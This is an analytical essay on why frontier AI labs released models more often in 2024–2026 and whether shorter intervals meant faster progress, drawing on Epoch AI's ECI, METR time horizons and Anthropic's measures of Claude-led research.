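OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute (the total number of operations in the final training run) for each whole-numbered GPT than for the one before. GPT-5 broke this pattern, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. Epoch argues that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute.

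Until about September 2024, most language models had 100 times as much pretraining as post-training. Then researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pretraining. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling post-training costs another $4 million, while tripling pretraining costs another $400 million. Epoch AI estimates that developers using the new methods could match such a model's performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. It calls the tenfold saving a rough figure, partly because it varies between benchmarks.

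OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. According to Epoch AI, it didn't mainly because of the time required. A larger model takes longer to work through each task in reinforcement learning, which makes every experiment slower and more expensive, and the extra training tasks would have taken time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A new pretraining run would have taken months and delayed GPT-5 further.

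Epoch AI wrote this in September 2025 from outside estimates, but the losses OpenAI published a year later fit it well. As Mowshowitz points out, GPT-5.2 still had about the same loss as GPT-4, and OpenAI did not get back to GPT-4.5's level until GPT-5.5, in April 2026. So for over a year, OpenAI sold a series of better models built on weaker base models than GPT-4.5's. A smaller base model makes each round of post-training faster, which is probably part of why OpenAI could release so many versions in the GPT-5 generation.

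The saving shrinks as post-training grows. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would reach 10% after four months and equal pretraining after eight. At that point, tripling post-training would double the total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs, and predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. The falling losses of OpenAI's models in 2026 are consistent with that but don't confirm it, since better methods can also lower the loss. Kaplan says that such algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to the growth of capabilities in recent years.

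### Competition for customers

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) reports what developers and customers told the American broadcaster CNBC about the releases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that all the companies were iterating faster, and that part of that week's rush was due to everyone being back from their summer holidays. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame's business school, said that developers were competing for a share of customers' budgets and had to keep reminding customers that they were innovating at least as fast as their rivals.

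These customers can easily switch suppliers. Cawley reported that a model's traffic has a half-life of six weeks, so a developer that falls behind can lose business within a single release interval. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public, which gave them another reason to appear active.

Some customers would prefer fewer releases. Zhen Lu, who runs the cloud computing company Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem and that companies had to keep attracting attention. Suresh Vasudevan, the head of Clockwork Systems, said that if his company wanted to compare ten models for a task, it might test only five because the tests use expensive computing time.

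Competition better explains why developers want to release quickly than why they became able to. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already competing hard in 2024, when the wait for a new GPT or Claude Opus was typically six months or longer. Since then, developers under pressure have become able to respond with another round of post-training. Noah Faro of the financial AI company Farsight told CNBC that, apart from GPT-6 Astra, most of that week's releases were upgrades of existing models.

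Competition can also bunch releases together, which people can mistake for a faster pace. Abbasi didn't think it was a coincidence that so many companies had picked the same week, and Faro said that companies can guess each other's plans from industry gossip and from how much cloud computing capacity is free. If one company brings a launch forward by ten days to match a rival, the interval before that launch gets shorter and the one after it gets longer, so the average interval stays the same.

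### More compute and cheaper tiers

More chips let a developer finish a training run of a given size sooner, or do several runs and many more experiments at once. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a smaller share a year before. Other companies still held most of the supply, so OpenAI and Anthropic could use their sales revenue to outbid them and expand faster than the world's total compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

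This explanation fits the record fairly well, because the two companies whose compute and revenue grew so fast are the two whose release rates clearly rose. But that pattern doesn't show how much of the change compute explains, and Meta went more than a year without a major release despite having plenty of chips.

Developers also add to the number of launches by releasing cheaper tiers. They can make a cheaper model by distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a large model's full answers or the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than ordinary text. Distillation takes far less computation than getting a small model to the same level on its own. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI could have used distillation to make a larger GPT-5 cheaper and faster to run.

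OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days after the larger GPT-6 Astra. This is roughly the order we would expect if OpenAI had distilled them from Astra, but it could equally have trained all three in parallel.

### AI doing AI research

AI models now write most of the code at Anthropic and run many of its experiments, and one might expect that to speed up releases. In September 2026 the company published a measure of it in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The share of its AI research and development that Claude led was:

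| Month of 2026 | Share led by Claude |
|---|---|
| February | under 1% |
| May | 12% |
| July | 22% |
| August | 26% |

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic arrived at these numbers by sampling about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the result on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude did not reach AL5 in any of the work Anthropic measured, but it was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

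The rise is probably too steep to be an artefact, but the level should be treated with some caution because Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude's own contribution. The sample also includes work that was done only because Claude could do it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026 and that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Such work raises Claude's share without speeding up the development of the next model.

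The share of tasks that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster development goes. If tasks had to follow one another, the 26% that Claude leads took no time at all, and the rest took as long as before, development would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast, and a 60-day interval would shrink to 44 days. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that it doesn't lead. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even researchers who produce four times as much still have to wait for training runs to finish and for colleagues to review the results.

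In the only close look outsiders have had, evaluators at METR were given access to internal information and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Tom's Hardware similarly complains that *When AI builds itself* doesn't separate the gains due to AI from those due to more compute, more data and human research.

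Ethan Mollick remarked that only Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be shipping faster. His remark suggests a testable inference that if AI is speeding up research inside a lab, the lab should release models more often. 新智元 goes further and cites Anthropic's figures to explain why releases have become so frequent.

The Opus series doesn't support this. Claude's share of the research more than doubled between May and August 2026, but the intervals before the Opus releases of May, July and September lengthened from 42 to 57 and then 60 days. The biggest fall in the Opus interval came in mid-2025, well before Claude led even 1% of the work. The wider acceleration started even earlier, since Epoch AI dates the faster growth of the best ECI score to April 2024.

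A weaker version of the inference is still plausible. Claude was helping with research long before it led any. Code output per engineer at Anthropic was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, after the company introduced its coding tool, Claude Code. This matches the timing of the change in the Opus series. Faster research may also take some months to turn into a product, in which case the effect of the summer of 2026 would not be visible yet.

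More importantly, release intervals are a poor test of research speed. A lab that doubles its speed can release twice as often, but it can also keep its schedule and make each version better, or add tiers. Anthropic added two tiers, Fable and Mythos, in 2026. So the intervals count against the idea that AI-led research caused the faster cadence, but they are little help in judging whether it made progress faster. Mollick's comparison between labs has another weakness, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and compute also grew unusually fast, and either kind of growth could produce the same pattern.

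### What lengthens the intervals

Safety tests, reviews and longer training runs all delay a model, but delaying every model by the same amount doesn't change the interval between releases. If a developer adds a three-week test to each release, the first release after the change comes three weeks late, and so does every later one, so only the interval before that first release gets longer. The test lengthens every interval only if it becomes a bottleneck, for example because one team does all the testing and can handle only one model at a time. Such a team would limit the developer to about 17 releases a year, far more than any one tier gets now.

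Anthropic's recent delay is an example of a one-time shift. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the model). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers may not notice for some time, because Anthropic already had three unreleased models by November and can continue post-training them. The strongest of these scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 on the AECI.

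If Epoch AI's calculation is right, pretraining runs should stop getting longer at around nine months, so each new base model would not keep taking longer than the last. Developers can also avoid much of the delay from longer runs by overlapping them.

Staged access delays public release without necessarily slowing development. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 began 13 days before the general release. Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in June it released Fable 5, which has the same pretraining loss, to everyone. Anthropic has since shortened that wait. *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google. ARD #154* (Parekh, 2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different restrictions, released together. The public gets the version with full safeguards, while vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences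 get the less restricted one through programmes that Anthropic built with the US government.

Government review could slow releases, because an agency might have to examine models from every developer. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's proposals for legislation include compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI development. Existing laws are narrower. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 training operations as the threshold for a frontier model, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. Anthropic has asked for a threshold ten times lower.

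Pachocki has suggested that developers agree on levels of pretraining loss and not go below each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that this would push developers towards more reinforcement learning on smaller base models. If he is right, the limit could delay new base models for months while developers kept releasing new versions every few weeks.

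## Do shorter intervals mean faster progress or smaller steps?

Shorter intervals have mostly meant smaller steps. Anthropic took more than 14 months to replace Claude 3 Opus with Opus 4, then released six more Opus models in the next 14 months, and the series improved only slightly faster. Language models as a whole probably have improved faster since 2024, but the larger number of releases doesn't explain it. The size of the speed-up is uncertain because nobody has a scale of AI capability on which every point represents the same amount of improvement.

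### The arithmetic of smaller steps

Over any period,

yearly gain = releases per year × average gain per release

Shorter intervals between releases mean faster progress only if the steps don't shrink in proportion. If the best ECI score rises by 15 points a year and two releases produce the whole rise, each adds 7.5 points on average. If twelve releases produce it, each adds an average of 1.25 points, and the pace is the same.

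The Opus series comes close to a natural experiment, because Anthropic's slow and fast periods lasted about equally long. Epoch AI's ECI scores from September 2026 give these gains:

| Period | New models | Total gain | Average gain per model | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4 (March 2024 to May 2025) | 1 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 13.6 |
| Opus 4 to Opus 5 (May 2025 to July 2026) | 6 | 18.6 | 3.1 | 15.8 |

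Anthropic's release rate rose about sixfold, while the yearly gain rose by about a sixth.

Small steps are also hard to measure. Opus 4.7 scored 0.95 points above Opus 4.6, but the 90% interval for Opus 4.7 alone is 3.6 points wide. GPT-5.1 scored 0.4 points below GPT-5, the model it replaced. If a developer released a model every month, the ECI could not distinguish most of the steps from no improvement.

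The releases in between also affect how large a step feels. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That is 5.2 doublings in 34 months and 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or about one every six months in both cases. Epoch AI also found large gains on the well-known benchmarks of each period, but this is weaker evidence because it looked for tests that the older model had struggled with, which left the newer one plenty of room to improve.

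Even so, Ho and colleagues noted that many people were less impressed by GPT-5 than they had been by GPT-4. One likely reason is that they had already seen most of the improvement in intermediate models such as o3. GPT-5 scored 23.8 ECI points higher than GPT-4 but only 2.9 points higher than o3.

### How long each model has led

By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 had the highest ECI for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. (Epoch AI uses the date in Claude 3 Opus's technical name; counting to its launch gives 356 days.) The next longest leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Between GPT-4 and June 2026, seventeen models led, for a median of about seven weeks.

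The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the recent changes at the top as faster but smaller. This is true in comparison with GPT-4's year, but it isn't clearly true of the period since. Epoch AI's September scores allow a comparison of the eight changes of leader from April 2024 to June 2025 with the eight from August 2025 to June 2026:

| Changes of leader | Median days since the previous change | Median gain | Average gain | Gain per year |
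|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo to o3-pro | 48 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 48 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

The typical lead did not get shorter. The median step grew, and the average step shrank only because o1-mini and o1 had each added more than six points in late 2024. The leading company changed less often than the leading model, since 12 of the 17 leaders in the September table came from OpenAI and many of them replaced another OpenAI model.

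Some of these changes may not have been real. Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 by 0.3 points, when both scores were uncertain by several points in each direction. Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the version of the index that Epoch AI used to measure the leads, but 0.8 points ahead in the September version because Epoch AI had refitted the index with new data.

Epoch AI thinks several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes. Under a stricter test, a model becomes the new leader only if its 90% interval lies entirely above the previous leader's. Only six models after GPT-4 pass (o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro), and they arrived about four months apart on average. GPT-4's lead would have lasted 18 months.

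Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, found a similar interval on a different index, compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. From November 2025 to August 2026, the major labs released about 20 models a month, with no upward or downward trend. Most of these models did not raise the top score. Gains of three points or more came about 3.5 months apart, with smaller gains in between. Because the record covers less than ten months, the 3.5-month figure can be based on only two or three intervals.

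Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, argues that most buyers don't need the best model. He points out that 84% of the traffic to leading models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many developers, went to models scoring more than 10% below the best. He acknowledges that this figure leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. He also reports that more of the companies he backs are choosing smaller and open models. That financial interest matters more for his argument than for his count of releases, which fits Epoch AI's data well.

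Frequent releases can leave the frontier unchanged. Epoch AI's table lists 20 models released between 12 June and 13 August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, but none scored higher than Fable 5, released on 9 June.

### The acceleration of 2024

The frontier may still have sped up for other reasons. Epoch AI tested for a speedup by fitting two connected straight lines to the best ECI score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet and kept the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it, 1.85 times as steep.

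Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used standard scores that penalise the more flexible fit. The two-line fit still scored better, both on the original data and in 80% to 90% of 2,000 random resamplings, depending on the penalty. But the estimates rest on only 17 record-setting models. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the change in slope could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. METR's time horizon data showed a smaller speed-up of 40%, in October 2024.

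That whole range of dates for the acceleration ends before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, even though people usually credit reasoning models with the acceleration. The early dates may be a side effect of the method, which fits two lines that have to meet. Such lines cannot represent a sudden jump, so the best fit puts the corner before the jump and climbs towards it.

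Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis avoids this by fitting separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year, and the non-reasoning line rises 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

The contrast between 14 and 6 probably overstates the effect of reasoning, because the 6 is an average of one nearly flat year and one fast one. GPT-4 was so far ahead of other models that the record barely moved for a year after its release. The best models without reasoning then gained 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and that faster progress began before anyone could use a reasoning model.

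### Testing the acceleration on four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most thorough attempt to determine whether progress accelerated. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes that Epoch AI built with the same kind of statistics as the ECI. One combines mathematics tests, from school competitions to research-level problems, and the other uses WeirdML's machine-learning tasks.

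Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways. Two apply the counting rules from its list of releases, one keeping only record-setting models and the other only the main numbered models of three companies. The other two turn the records into daily series, either by carrying the best score forward until a better model appears or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next.

It then fitted eight curves to each series, where t is time in years and the other letters are numbers that the fitting procedure chooses:

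| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, then a new constant pace |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one bend | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
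| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Gains that grow by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at a finite date |

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data they hadn't seen, with a method called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. It then added one more observation, fitted the curves again and repeated the process until the data ran out. The score for each curve was

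error = √(average of (predicted score − actual score)²)

Epoch AI calculated this for several distances into the future but decided in advance to rely mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. It also repeated the comparison leaving out individual observations or blocks of days, and considered a curve a serious alternative if it did better than the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these repeats.

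Separating reasoning models from the others gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on at least one measure, so the study supports a speed-up but does not establish its exact shape.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

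The measures that accelerated all consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas. The reasoning split was also made with hindsight, because Epoch AI chose the candidate curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had arrived in 2024 and done well.

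### How frequent releases can look like faster progress

Epoch AI drew straight lines between records because carrying the best score forward can create a false acceleration. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by exactly one point a month. The developer releases it once a year for two years, at scores of 100 and 112. In the third year it starts releasing every two months, at 124, 126, 128 and so on, and it continues that way in the fourth. The average score over each year is then:

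| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the last release forward | 100 | 112 | 129 | 141 |
| Draw a line between releases | 106 | 118 | 130 | 142 |

Carrying each score forward until the next release gives yearly gains of 12, 17 and 12 points, so progress seems to speed up by about 40% in the third year and then slow down again. Drawing straight lines between releases gives the true gain of 12 points every year.

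Users do gain the extra five points, because their model is now on average one month behind the developer's best instead of six. But they gain them only once, and the developer's research is no faster. Shortening the interval again, from two months to one, would add only half a point.

The interpolated line, however, shows improvements before users had them, and it can't be drawn past the latest release. It is a better guide to the developer's progress than to what customers could do on a given day.

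Frequent releases can also distort the fit by giving some periods more data points than others. Epoch AI therefore calculated its errors both per release and per day. Its main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data, which is good evidence that the acceleration isn't an effect of cadence.

Even after interpolation, frequent releases can still inflate the record. A record is the highest of many imprecise scores, so the more models Epoch AI scores, the more likely an overestimate is to set the record. If 20 equally good models have scores with a standard error of 1.25 points, roughly that of Opus 4.8, the best score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. With five models, it would be about 1.5 points too high. That difference of less than a point is small compared with progress of 14 points a year.

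### Do the steps have a size at all?

All of this assumes that a one-point gain on the ECI represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that in theory it does, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend should mean faster progress.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Degrees Celsius do, since going from 10 to 20 degrees adds as much temperature as going from 20 to 30. A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that she is 50% better.

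Two measures can rank models in the same order but give very different sizes for the steps between them. For example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 25 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 when measured in minutes of time horizon, but slightly smaller when measured in doublings of the horizon. It was possibly twice as large on Ho and colleagues' index.

Treating minutes as a direct measure of progress gives odd results. Lewis gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. By that measure, this one update added 426 minutes and would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same is true of any quantity that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth put together.

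The ECI looks more sensible, but Lewis points out that its units depend on an assumption. Epoch AI uses a logistic curve to turn benchmark scores into capability. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with its ends cut off, which fitted the scores about equally well but implies different distances between the same scores.

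Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because replacing every ECI score with the model's rank hardly changes the overall picture. But he argues that rank would be a terrible measure of progress, because it depends on how many models a company releases. He imagines that Anthropic has a far stronger model, Claude Cthulhu, and releases it on 1 January 2027. If Anthropic releases nothing else before then, the top rank goes up by one. If it releases 100 small upgrades first, the top rank goes up by about 100, although the same model arrives on the same day.

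Lewis's more serious worry is that benchmarks change along with the models, because researchers design them to distinguish between the models of their time. When reasoning models appeared in 2024, so did many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. He finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Testing reasoning models on what they do best could have made steady progress look like an acceleration.

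The time horizon may have the same flaw. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single software actions, and most of the others are longer jobs. If a job takes ten actions and fails when any of them fails, a model whose success rate on each action rises from 90% to 95% will see its success rate on the whole job rise from 35% to 60% (0.9¹⁰ and 0.95¹⁰). The same improvement therefore adds 5 percentage points on the short tasks and 25 on the long ones. Lewis finds that METR's raw scores begin to rise faster at about 25%, which is where the short tasks run out. If he is right, the ECI and the time horizon give similar results for 2024 partly because they have the same flaw.

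WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, shows no acceleration, which also fits Lewis's explanation. But he calls his evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may separate models more sharply while the ECI corrects for this properly, as it is designed to, in which case the speed-up would be real.

### Which claims survive

Part of Lewis's case is widely accepted. One commenter on the EA Forum version of his essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Another said that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, so a straight line on one is consistent with an exponential on the other. A commenter on the LessWrong copy noted that the two measures have a 0.85 correlation. Lewis replied that this correlation supports the idea that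 models can be more or less capable in general, but doesn't settle how large the differences are.

The best reply to him starts from his own concession that people can often rank differences as well as things. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is plainly larger, even though nobody has a unit of democracy. He also accepts that capability is closer to the ECI than to some absurd distortion of it. Such a scale can support coarse comparisons but not fine ones. The six-point steps to o1-mini and o1 were probably larger than the one-point steps just before them, but it would be unwise to draw conclusions from the difference between average steps of 2.6 and 1.9 points.

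Several findings hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. The length of a lead depends on dates and on which model is better, so GPT-4's long lead and the median of seven weeks since then don't require equal units, although noise in the scores could still affect them. The finding of smaller steps within the Opus series also holds, because the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is only part of the way from Opus 4 to Opus 5. But we can't show from the order alone that the six steps together equal the single step before them, so the finding that Opus kept nearly the same pace does depend on the ECI.

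Some kind of speed-up in 2024 is still more likely than not, since it appears on three measures and in all four ways of preparing the data. But if Lewis is right about the tests, these measures are not independent, and "nearly twice as fast" describes the ECI rather than capability. Tunguz's remark that the best models had become two-thirds smarter since November 2025 is even less secure, because it also requires the scale to have a meaningful zero.

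*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier article that makes a similar argument, recommends using benchmarks to rank models and to track milestones, such as whether a model can do a particular task yet. It treats measures with natural units, including METR's time horizon, as more reliable. Lewis agrees that hours are equal units of time, but not that twice the hours means twice the capability. He thinks economic measures are the least bad, because a customer's willingness to pay for an upgrade at least shows what it is worth to that customer. Even with equal units, a trend may not last. One EA Forum commenter who liked revenue as a measure observed that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would match the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

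## What caused the large jumps of 2026?

Two changes in 2026 were much larger than the usual steps between versions. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 5.8 AECI points above the company's earlier trend. In November, OpenAI published pretraining losses showing that its base models had improved about seven times faster since February than in the years before. Much of Mythos Preview's lead probably came from a larger base model, though Anthropic's pace also seems to have picked up. OpenAI's base models probably improved so quickly because the company got pretraining working again after two years of little progress. It is harder to say how much AI sped up the research behind either jump, because Anthropic has kept most of the relevant evidence secret.

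### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

Until April 2026, Anthropic's best AECI score had risen along a nearly straight line. Anthropic's fit to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 has a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview came out on 7 April and scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and was only 1.0 point above the line, well within the error of the fit. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes a chart in which the company showed Opus 4.7 performing worse than Mythos, which it was withholding.

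Size is a simpler explanation for Mythos Preview's jump than a sudden acceleration in Anthropic's research, which one would expect to have helped Opus 4.7 too. Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier above Opus, and Anthropic charged about five times as much for it. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz takes the two models' results as a rough measure of how far the extra size lifted Mythos Preview above trend.

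However, Opus 4.7 isn't a clean control. Anthropic may have trained it partly by distilling Mythos Preview, and if so, it might have fallen below the line without that help. Opus 4.7 also couldn't show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research, because most of the work on Opus 4.7 was presumably finished before Mythos Preview was in wide use.

Some of the most striking test results also made the jump look bigger than it was. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, but *How good is Mythos?* notes that Opus 4.6 had already come very close. In another test, models had to exploit known crashes in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but almost all of its successes relied on the same two bugs, so learning to exploit those two can take a model from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding.

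### Why one model gives such different speed-ups

Anthropic estimated the speed-up in the system card for Mythos Preview, the report on tests and risks that it published with the model. The company kept only the models that had raised its best AECI score, picked one of them as a breakpoint, and fitted one line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to those after it. The speed-up is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

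Anthropic tried three breakpoints, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method, lists the results. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. With the break at Sonnet 4.5, the earliest of the three, it rises by a factor of 2.0.

The estimate more than doubles between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because the last line has only one new model on it, 61 days after the breakpoint. For a line that starts at the breakpoint and ends at a single later model,

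error in slope = error in score / time since the breakpoint

Anthropic's 95% intervals for recent models extend about four points in each direction. Over 61 days, a four-point error changes the slope by 24 points a year, which is more than the earlier slope itself. Over a full year, the same error would change it by only four. The slope depends as much on the launch date as on the score. If Anthropic had waited twice as long after Opus 4.6 to announce the same model, the later slope would have been about 34 points a year, and the speed-up 2.1 times instead of 4.28.

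Mythos Preview's score was also less certain than usual because most of the benchmarks in the AECI were too easy for it. Anthropic said the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method it used, and that it didn't know whether the new slope would last.

A more basic problem is that a single model can't distinguish a faster pace from a one-off step. If the old trend is a + bt, the two possibilities are

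one-off step: score = a + bt + J

faster pace: score = a + bt + c(t − t₀)

where t₀ is the date of the break, J is the height of the step and c is the extra slope. One model above the old line fits either formula perfectly with a suitable J or c. The formulas differ only in what they predict for later models. After a one-off step, comparable models stay 5.8 points above the old line. If the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, the gap keeps growing by about 13 points a year.

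### What later Claude models showed

At first the evidence favoured a one-off jump, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were both on the old trend. In July, Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 162.1. It was the first Opus model above the trend, and its score was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured, though statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3.

At the old pace, the Opus tier would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about September. Opus 5 reached it roughly seven weeks earlier. That lead is smaller than the uncertainty of four or five points, which equals about four months of progress, and distillation from the larger model could explain it. Anthropic didn't interpret Opus 5 as another change in the rate of progress.

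The autumn models are harder to reconcile with a single step. Kaplan's December figures put Fable 5.2 at 179.4, 18 points above the July figure for Mythos 5. The old slope would have added about six points between June and November, and a doubled slope about twelve. Some of the 18 points may come from Anthropic refitting the whole index for each report, but Anthropic describes such shifts as well within the error bars. Fable 5.2 also has a lower pretraining loss than Mythos 5's sibling Fable 5, so it could be called a second step, but taking such a step every few months would itself make the trend steeper.

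METR's assessment of Anthropic is also evidence of a faster pace. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October 2026 and conducted about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

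When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up shrank to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. The measured speed-up also depends on the index. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (ones in which a model acts over many steps), while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch AI's index. This may partly explain why the Opus series sped up by only about a sixth on the public ECI.

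The jump and the faster pace may both be real. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Starting the faster slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, raised the slope to 1.69 times the old one.

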